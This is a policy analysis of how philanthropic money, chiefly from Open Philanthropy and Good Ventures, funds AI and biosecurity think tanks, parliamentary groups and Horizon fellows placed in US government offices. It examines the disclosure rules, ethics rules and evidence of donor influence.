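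Britain's register of lobbyists covers only firms that contact ministers on behalf of paying clients, according to Sky News' *UK informal groups of MPs given £20m from external organisations since 2019* (2023). A think tank that argues its own case is not covered, whoever funds it.

Nonprofits on the European Union's Transparency Register must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget, and must state the amount. Organisations have to register before they can meet commissioners, so a think tank that wants such meetings must name a large donor that it could leave unnamed in Washington or London.

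### Published grants

Good Ventures, the biggest donor in this field, publishes more than most rich Americans do. Kavate sorted billionaires into six groups by openness, based mainly on his reporting on climate funders, and put Good Ventures in the most open group with the Gates Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Michael Bloomberg's philanthropy gave away $1.7 billion in 2022 without listing its grants online, and tax filings accounted for only $977 million of that.

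According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants in its databases, usually within a few months, though some entries combine several grants and some are not published until the grantee has announced the grant. In rare cases, staff may withhold a grant because publishing it could endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Until mid-2025, staff wrote a short summary of the grantee's work for most grants.

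The policy goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, announced that it would stop writing in detail about every grant because doing so took so much time. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported spending more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk that still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. He also wrote that even the date, amount and recipient of a grant could be misread, bring harassment, or reveal "our tactical approach to a contested issue" and so help opponents anticipate the next move. In such cases, which he expected to be rare, he generally planned to delay publication until staff had worked out how to explain the grant. Open Philanthropy would also use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested completeness.

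This exception is easy to defend for a human rights group working under a dictatorship, but harder to defend for advice to a democratic legislature, where opponents are supposed to be able to anticipate and answer an argument. Outsiders also can't count the missing entries. They can check some of them against Good Ventures' tax returns, but by the time those are available, the bill in question may have passed or failed.

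A published grant may not specify how the money will be used. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. In this case, Open Philanthropy also published his choice, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

### Names without numbers

Recipients often name a donor more readily than they give the sum. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, is the best-known investigation of this money. Its subjects included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants. A CSET spokesperson confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, which would also be true of a funder who gave 20 per cent. By Politico's account,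 Open Philanthropy supplied almost all the money.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices. The funder's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on them since, explaining that the number was "in flux" and depended on how many fellows and host offices chose to extend for another year. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked what portion of its current funding came from the funder.

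Levine's reason explains why he couldn't give a final total, but not why he couldn't give the amount spent so far. Zwetsloot's silence about the share matters more, because an outsider needs that figure to test his claim of independence.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks and helps place experts in it, did not name a donor that gave over £1 million in its 2022 annual report. According to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the report described the donor as a private foundation that focused mainly on impact investing (investing for social benefit as well as profit), social responsibility and grants to benefit poorer countries. The report did name the Powoki Foundation, which had given $100,000, less than a tenth as much.

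A foundation devoted to investing presumably holds investments. If it is anonymous, officials can't check whether it has invested in the AI or biotechnology companies whose regulation the think tank wants to influence. Donors do have innocent reasons to ask for anonymity, and such a foundation may simply not want applications from other think tanks.

Open Philanthropy's publication of a later grant to the same think tank is much more informative, but it doesn't settle how much the think tank depends on Open Philanthropy, because only the think tank can say how much it raised elsewhere. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records £4 million over three years and a promise to match other donations pound for pound up to a further £3 million. If the think tank raised exactly £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million out of £10 million, or 70 per cent. If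 it raised £9 million elsewhere, the share would fall to about 44 per cent.

### Money that passes through several hands

Some funds collect money from donors and then make grants in their own name, a practice called regranting. The recipient can truthfully name the fund as its source without identifying the original donor.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations shows how this works. All-party groups are informal groups of British MPs and peers who share an interest. They get no public budget, so outside organisations often pay for a secretariat to run events and write briefings. Sky News counted more than £20 million in outside support for all such groups between the 2019 election and January 2023.

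Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in 2017, with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to push back against political short-termism. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, put its costs at £63,500 for the thirteen months to June 2021. That paid for less than two full-time staff, while the group's membership grew from 80 to 108 parliamentarians. They named two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the group over $250,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, the platform that hosts the Long-Term Future Fund, had given it over $60,000, according to EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

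The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are both regranting funds. People who follow the field know that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, but a backbench MP may never have heard of the fund or of Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people, so readers mainly learn from its name what sort of grantmakers chose the project, which may be enough. Naming the original donor matters most when one person supplies most of a fund's money.

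The APPG for Future Generations named its funders in a report that Brian and Hilton posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers least needed the information. *About the Secretariat*, on the group's own website, says that the staff are organisationally separate from their funders but does not name the funders.

Parliament's rules were looser when the group began. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) required a group to register outside benefits worth more than £1,500 a year, including money that a donor gave specifically for a secretariat. But a charity that ran the secretariat from its general funds only had to be ready to name commercial donors of more than £5,000, so a philanthropic foundation that supported the charity could go unnamed.

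The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) warned that commercial interests could be buying access through these groups, and proposed stricter rules, which the Commons approved that July. Groups must now register whoever funds an outside secretariat, and declare their sources of funding whenever they communicate with ministers or public officials. The second rule is unusual because it makes the people giving the advice responsible for disclosure, so officials don't have to look anything up.

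The officers of an all-party parliamentary group must investigate whether a foreign government is the "eventual funder" of its secretariat, but they have no matching duty to trace private money that has passed through a fund. The rules also don't exclude private money from abroad, so an American or Estonian philanthropist can still pay for a secretariat. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether lobbyists who run a secretariat could take money from overseas, the reply in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026) cited only the rule on governments. That rule bans foreign governments only from funding secretariats, although mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) described it more broadly as a ban on funding from foreign governments. Groups may accept other benefits from foreign governments if they register them, as a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel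 Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* confirmed.

Even a strict rule of this kind would miss some influence. Brian and Hilton reported drafting words for the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse to use in a May 2021 debate, in which she called for a law to protect future generations and mentioned nuclear proliferation, pandemics and future technologies. MPs often use drafts from charities, and she presumably agreed with what she said. But nobody listening in the chamber could have known that two longtermist funds had paid for the drafting.

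The funders were not always well informed either. Hilton, who posts as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, recalled that the group's topics moved towards defence and Ukraine when his colleague Caroline Baylon took over most of the work in 2022. He thought that effective altruist funders may for a while have paid for work that didn't match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly. So a donor's name is an imperfect guide to the advice. (The group lost its registration in March 2024, when a family emergency took Baylon away and there was no money for cover, and came back in November 2025.)

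### The foreign-agent letter

Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a much stronger disclosure law, the one that requires foreign agents to register. On 21 November 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether foreign organisations were influencing American AI policy without registering. His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit.

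The Foreign Agents Registration Act comes closer than most American laws to requiring disclosure at the moment someone tries to influence policy. Congress passed it in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. It applies to people who engage in political activities in the United States for a "foreign principal", which can be a private organisation abroad as well as a government. Political activities include anything intended to influence an American official, or a section of the public, on US policy. People must register if they act at the principal's order, request, direction or control, and in some cases if the principal pays for a major part of their activities. Registered agents report their contacts and finances to the Justice Department, label the material they distribute, and give their registration statement to any congressional committee they testify before.

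In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz alleged that the Centre's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. He also alleged that the Centre had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate AI forum, and seemed to have helped shape federal guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cited it several times. It was also co-hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and noted that its director lived in Britain and that most of its officers and board members were foreign citizens.

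The definitions are broad enough to make this a serious legal argument. But the letter treats the Centre as the foreign principal and then concludes that the Centre should register, while the law requires the agent to register. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Senator Urges DOJ To Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), avoids this problem by treating the American branch as the agent of its foreign leadership. The Act also exempts activities that don't predominantly serve a foreign interest, and a nonprofit working on AI safety could argue that its work benefits Americans as much as anyone. The research collaborations and shared conference with the British government show contact, but not direction or control.

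Cruz asked for the Justice Department's records on the Centre by 12 December, about five weeks before the administration changed. Wiley Rein expected more enforcement the following year. In February 2025, however, the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to focus on civil enforcement and guidance, and to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, which would not include public comments on a federal proposal.

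The Act would in any case be a poor remedy for the concern about concentrated donors, because its registration requirement depends on where the principal is. CSET doesn't have to register for taking $97 million from an American funder, while a British institute with twenty small donors might have to register.

### Skaggs's case for full disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that funding congressional fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI companies. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said. As a comparison, he asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a powerful pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional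 offices through an ostensibly arm's-length foundation.

The comparison is persuasive because most people would want to know about the AIPAC fellows even if each was honest and took no instructions. Skaggs's argument requires only that members of Congress and voters judge advice partly by its source and that an intermediary makes the source harder to see, so he doesn't need to show that anyone controls Horizon's fellows.

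Horizon's defenders can say that AIPAC exists to win particular votes, while Zwetsloot described the fellowship as "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy funded many groups that don't especially share its concerns about catastrophe. If so, a Horizon fellow's funding predicts less about her advice than an AIPAC fellow's would, which weakens the suspicion of bias. She could still disclose her funding in a sentence.

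Skaggs makes a stronger case for disclosure than for his charge of masking. Politico traced much of the network through published material, including Horizon's online biographies of its fellows and a page on Open Philanthropy's website that described fellows "drafting legislation". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI rights, told Politico that it was "all kind of hidden". Most of it is better described as scattered. An aide with ten minutes before a hearing can't piece it together the way a reporter with several weeks can.

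It is also unclear how far up the chain of funders full disclosure should go. A fellow could truthfully say that Horizon pays her, that Open Philanthropy funds Horizon, or that the money comes from an early investor in Anthropic. An office would learn more from each answer, and the last could matter a lot for a bill on licensing AI companies. A workable rule might be to name every funder whose withdrawal would end the work, and any direct financial interest that funder has in the subject.

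### What disclosure can fix

If experts named their funders whenever they gave advice, officials could better judge how many independent opinions they were hearing. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET testified together before a Senate subcommittee on long-term AI risks. A senator could reasonably have taken them for two unconnected experts, although Open Philanthropy funded both institutions. The senator would have needed to know both who funded each institution and how much they gave, since CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, while RAND has long relied mainly on government contracts.

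However, published grant records don't include policy advice. They could not have revealed the AI licensing proposal that Alstott had privately shared with congressional staff that spring, and they can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind.

Officials may also use the information badly. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the volunteers guessed high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The result may not apply to Senate staff, who are used to hearing from interested parties. Still, a funding disclosure at the top of a memo may reassure readers when it should prompt them to check the argument.

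Donors who disclose their grants also make themselves easier to criticise. Reporters can trace Open Philanthropy's grants far more easily than gifts through a donor-advised fund or election spending by groups that don't name their donors, so the volume of press criticism reflects a donor's openness as well as its influence. If only open donors face this criticism, others will learn to publish less. Requiring everyone who advises officials to disclose their funding, as British parliamentary groups must, would treat donors more equally, though American courts might well resist forcing private groups to name their donors.

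Finally, disclosure can't supply a second opinion where one donor has funded all the main institutes, as in work on engineered pandemics.

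## Outside-funded staff inside government

Unlike think tank staff, who advise officials from outside, fellows placed in government work in a public office, under its managers and on its business, while an outside funder pays their salaries. Most of the dispute over this arrangement concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also places some of its fellows in think tanks.

### How a fellow gets a desk

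Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a job board's copy of Horizon's own notice, describes how Horizon selects and places fellows. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do short paid work tests. Horizon trains those it accepts online and part-time from January to March, teaching them how the federal government works, how to write a policy memo, and the current debates in AI and biosecurity policy. After a weekend of meetings in Washington, they spend April and May talking to possible hosts that Horizon introduces. Most get several offers and choose one. From the summer, Horizon pays their salary and benefits, and the host directs and supervises their work.

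Full fellows in the 2026 cohort earn the equivalent of $113,000 a year and recent graduates $75,000, with another $15,000 for health care. Placements last a year for full fellows, who may get a second term, and six months for recent graduates. More than 90 per cent of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

The host gets a staff member at no cost, and a year later it can hire someone it has already tried out. Horizon selects the pool of candidates and decides what they study first, and the host then chooses whom to take and what work to give them.

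### A project that began inside its funder

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, got the idea for its fellowship while hiring at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy were risky hires, and that few programmes existed to train them. He had no legal entity of his own, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to house the fellowship for its first cohort in 2022. Zwetsloot said he ran it independently. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the funder "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows.

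The plan was for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, nevertheless gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as a separate nonprofit. (Some of the largest gifts listed for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* came through donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't tell how far the dependence has fallen.)

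Politico counted more than a dozen fellows in October 2023, and by July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reported over 100 fellows and alumni. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Other fellows went to the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce, the White House, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

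The placement of the first fellows alarmed critics in 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press.

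Politico also found a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship was open to people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes and the long-run effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship, and both organisations said they didn't screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

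That passage shows what the funder hoped for, but an invitation to people who share an interest doesn't show that Horizon turned away anyone who lacked it. Effective altruists would have heard about the programme anyway, because the movement's own opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Horizon could therefore choose among its applicants neutrally and still end up with many effective altruists. No published survey of fellows' opinions seems to exist. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' views varied widely, and some have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

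The fellows' fields are perhaps more revealing than the choice of people. Nearly all the fellows in 2023 worked on AI or biotechnology (one worked on space), the fields of Open Philanthropy's two largest catastrophic-risk programmes. A donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to those fields gains from extra staff there, whatever their individual views. But the fellows' work is more varied than the critics suggest. Zwetsloot mentioned one fellow who helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, and others who worked on auditing AI tools for fairness and on biotechnology research in Russia.

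### Two sets of rules

Nonprofits and universities can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. Congress passed it mainly to help state and local governments, which were growing fast and needed federal expertise. Within about five years, federal agencies were using it to bring in outsiders (Cui, Ho and colleagues, *Governing by Assignment*, 2024). Assignments require a written agreement and last up to two years, with a possible extension of two more (PolicyRisk, *OPM Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*, 2026). Assignees keep their outside job and may keep its salary, which can be much higher than a government one. The home institution may pay, or the agency may reimburse some or all of the cost.

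Ethics laws treat assignees as federal employees, so the main conflict-of-interest statute bars them from working on official matters that affect their own finances or their outside employer's. The statute doesn't cover the policy goals of a foundation that funds the employer. The use of assignees long predates the dispute over AI and extends well beyond it. In 2022, assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation.

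Politico described the IPA as also covering fellows on Capitol Hill, but members and committees take them under their own chamber's ethics rules. The Senate forbids private subsidies of its work, but the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* makes an exception for fellowships that are primarily for the fellow's education rather than for getting the office's work done. That condition is hard to reconcile with Horizon's public case that the government lacks expertise and its fellows supply it. It is even harder to reconcile with what fellows do. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes them as often indistinguishable from permanent staff, writing legislation and speeches and representing their member in meetings.

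Senate offices must report who pays a fellow, and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter, and at the end, but they often haven't. Tim Stretton, a policy analyst at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), described the gaps to a House committee. His *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* reported that about 16 per cent of the Senate report forms filed between 1988 and 2016 did not name the source of the pay. In one programme, 76 per cent of the alumni who had worked in the Senate had no paperwork on file. The House kept no records of fellows when he testified.

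### Cruz's letters and the Buchanan papers

On 1 July 2024 Senator Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation to ask who had done the work required by President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order had set agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House announced in April 2024 that they had met every 180-day deadline while hiring only 150 people into AI roles.

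Senator Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), listed four possibilities: agencies could have hired more staff, paused other projects, added to existing employees' duties, or brought in AI fellows through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, quoted the same sentence but replaced the first three possibilities with an ellipsis, leaving only the fellows. The release also blamed "Big Tech companies", although the act lets nonprofits, universities and other governments lend staff, but not ordinary companies. Its two examples of outside funders were the billionaires Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz.

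Cruz's complaint about records was much stronger. The science foundation had asked for money to support 1,630 IPA positions without saying which organisations the staff came from. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the Government Accountability Office had found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked the data to know how often agencies used the programme. Cruz asked for names, duties and copies of the agreements by 15 July. When the Washington Examiner returned to the letters in April 2026, it reported no reply from any agency, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

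The newspaper did obtain papers on one appointment under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help craft AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

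The reimbursement meant that taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's White House work, which undercuts the usual charge of outside funding. The papers do document that a founder went into government and recruited from the think tank he had just left. Administrations of both parties hire people they already know, but in this case one donor had funded the think tank where the two men worked together.

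The newspaper's more serious suggestion was about motive. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Buchanan entered the White House, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. This is weak evidence that Moskovitz directed Buchanan's work, since Anthropic's letter came years after the policy began and many people with no tie to Moskovitz wanted China to have fewer chips. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

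Federal agencies have continued to bring in outside staff under Trump. In a 2026 spending plan, the Office of Personnel Management set aside money mainly to reimburse nonprofits, universities and other bodies for designers and engineers lent under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) updated the procedure for laboratory staff assignments that need the Secretary's approval, with the stated aim of improving oversight.

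Horizon has also expanded. In July 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to put experienced people into executive offices working on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Pay runs from $170,000 to over $200,000, and starts at $250,000 for senior fellows. The range for the ordinary fellowship's 2027 cohort is $78,000 to over $190,000, according to a notice at Rutgers. In 2023 Zwetsloot had warned against paying fellows so much that they wouldn't later accept a government salary. The new fellowship has a different purpose, which is to recruit people who can contribute from the first day, but some of them will probably earn more than the officials supervising them.

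### Stretton's rule

Stretton told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their funders could gain. He thought Horizon's fellows did both, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of this is already Senate policy. The Senate Ethics Committee says that a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Two words in that sentence decide most cases. "Primarily" matters because a fellowship with many donors may have no main one. "Interest" could mean only money, or it could include causes that the funder cares about. The consequences for other schemes differ a great deal:

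| Fellow | Barred if "interest" means money | Barred if it includes policy goals |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee on a committee that oversees the company | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear society fellow on nuclear policy | Arguably | Yes |
| AAAS fellow | Depends on the sponsor | Often |
| TechCongress fellow on AI | Probably not | Depends on the donors |
| Horizon fellow on AI | Arguably, while the main donor holds AI shares | Yes, if one donor still supplies most of the money |
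| Presidential Innovation Fellow | No | No |

Stretton's example for the first row is a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, then run by a Lockheed Martin subsidiary. In 2015 and 2016 the fellow worked for the Senate energy committee, which has jurisdiction over the national laboratories.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places fellows on behalf of many scientific societies, so the rule has to apply to each sponsor as well as to the association. Stretton found a fellow who had named the AAAS as the source of funding when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that exists to benefit its members. The American Nuclear Society's fellows are a harder case. In ANS's *Former Congressional Fellows talk about the Hill*, a former fellow in Senator Dianne Feinstein's office praised the chance to help shape policy on nuclear power or on energy as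 a whole. A broad version of Stretton's rule would forbid this, though few people would call it a scandal.

Horizon's defenders prefer to compare it with TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by late 2025, 30 of whom became full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, who advise on subjects including AI and export controls. But the comparison isn't wholly independent, because Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000 and the AAAS $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Anyone applying the rule strictly would have to decide whether that money carries Good Ventures' interests with it.

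So the rule would not bar every scheme, but in its broad form it would bar most of the useful work in several of them. In his testimony, Stretton asked why an office would want an expert who can't work on her own subject, and answered that fellowships exist to educate the fellows and were never meant to provide free labour. He wanted Congress to pay for its own specialists. Zwetsloot also told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary, so the two men disagree mainly about what to do until then.

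POGO tested its own rule in a fellowship it ran in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend, made fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO directly or indirectly, and limited its conversations with them to matters such as pay and human resources. Stretton reported no undue burden. This is fair evidence that the rule can work for a watchdog group whose concerns cover a small part of a congressional office's work. But Horizon recruits AI specialists to work on AI, and the same promise would leave many of them with little they could work on.

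Horizon instead relies on screening its donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want to influence specific policy outcomes, and fundsforNGOs lists it as taking no corporate or government money. This would exclude a chip company that wanted an export rule changed, but not a foundation that simply wants more officials thinking about catastrophe, which is a fair description of Open Philanthropy. Horizon can also only judge a donor's purpose from what the donor reveals.

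Levine denied that money motivated anyone involved. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He would no longer gain personally if the shares rose, but the charity would have more to give away. A rule narrower than either reading in the table might work better. It would bar fellows from working on a bill when their main funder owns a company the bill would affect or pays other groups to lobby for the bill, but would otherwise let them work on the subject.

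Government-paid schemes avoid the problem. The government hires Presidential Innovation Fellows as full-time federal employees (Presidential Innovation Fellows, *Work with us*), but the 2026 class has only 17, spread over ten agencies (Nextgov, *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*, 2026). The US Tech Force is far larger. Euronews (2025) described it as an attempt to recruit about 1,000 technologists after the government had fired hundreds of thousands of workers. But private interests may enter there too, since OPM has said that industry partners will lend some of their workers for temporary government roles (FedScoop). Those workers raise a much more direct question of financial interest than Horizon's fellows do.

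### Has a fellow changed a bill?

Good evidence that a fellow changed an office's plans would be a draft from before the fellow's involvement, a memo in which the fellow proposed a change, and a later draft that adopted it. Testimony from colleagues that the office had intended something else would help. Blaming the donor would also require reason to think that a fellow with a different funder would have given different advice.

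No publicly known case involving Horizon comes close to this. The closest is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Senate later included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office had earlier hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time it joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a part in the act. The fellow may have steered Banks towards chip controls, but the evidence fits equally well with Banks already wanting them and taking on someone who could help.

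Horizon's own profiles describe its fellows' work more directly. One credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Another describes a data scientist at the Commerce Department bureau that administers such controls, who studied how they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The profiles show fellows working on policies that many effective altruists favour, but do not indicate whether the policies would have been different without them.

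The host offices mostly say that fellows carry out decisions and don't make them. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said his biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". A Cruz aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. One would expect these answers whether or not the fellows shaped policy, since no senator wants to say that an outside-paid assistant wrote the bill.

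Evidence about other sponsors is also scarce. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found at least two cases in which a senator mentioned a fellow's work on a bill that would probably have benefited the fellow's sponsor. It added that such information isn't usually public, and it did not claim that either sponsor had used its fellow to manipulate legislation.

Offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI, so comparing them with all other congressional offices would exaggerate the fellow's effect. A better test would compare the offices that got a fellow with the offices that the same fellow turned down, which is possible because most Horizon fellows get several offers. It would count the bills, amendments and hearing questions on catastrophic risk that each office produced over the next two years. The result would be rough, because the Washington Examiner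 counted only about fifteen congressional placements and some of the offices turned down would have taken a TechCongress fellow instead. It would still be more informative than anything published so far. Horizon, which arranges the matching, is probably the only organisation that knows which offices were turned down.

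## Whether funded think tanks and advocates are independent of their donors

Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow changed a bill, but RAND, a think tank that took Open Philanthropy money for its AI work, helped write a 2023 executive order. It is much harder to tell whether the money affected the advice. An adviser is independent of a donor if she would have given the same advice had the donor wanted something else. Nobody can observe what she would have said in that case, so the evidence has to be indirect, and the kind of evidence to look for depends on how the influence works.

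### Four kinds of influence

| Influence | How it works | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The donor tells the recipient what to conclude or drop | Emails, grant conditions, edited drafts, a report withdrawn after a phone call |
| Self-censorship | The recipient guesses what would annoy the donor and avoids it | Little on paper; people who say one thing privately and publish another, or speak up once the money ends |
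| Selection | The donor funds people who already agree | Recipients who held the same views before the first grant |
| Shared financial interest | The donor or adviser owns something that the advice would affect | Shareholdings, board seats, family ties; advice that helps the investment even where it harms the stated cause |

When funders deny influencing grantees, they mostly deny instructing them, and no email or grant agreement showing Open Philanthropy telling a think tank what to conclude seems to have become public.

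Selection is the easiest form of donor influence to find and to dismiss, because nobody involved behaves dishonestly. Suppose 20 of the 100 experts in a field want the government to license AI developers, and a donor who agrees with them pays ten of the 20 to work on policy full time. The 80 who disagree keep teaching and have no time for policy work. The ten give honest advice and may even be right, but a Senate office that consults only them will think experts unanimously support licensing, when experts actually oppose it four to one.

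### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums as he saw fit.

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, which Matheny divided among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund. Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, it gave $10 million over three years in September 2025 for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. These gifts alone total $38.5 million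 in about two and a half years.

Discretionary money is an odd way to buy conclusions, since a donor who wanted a particular report could have commissioned it. It suits a donor who trusts one person's judgement. Open Philanthropy expressed that trust in 2024, when it praised Matheny's record at IARPA (the research agency for US intelligence), at CSET and in the White House. It had already backed him by funding CSET.

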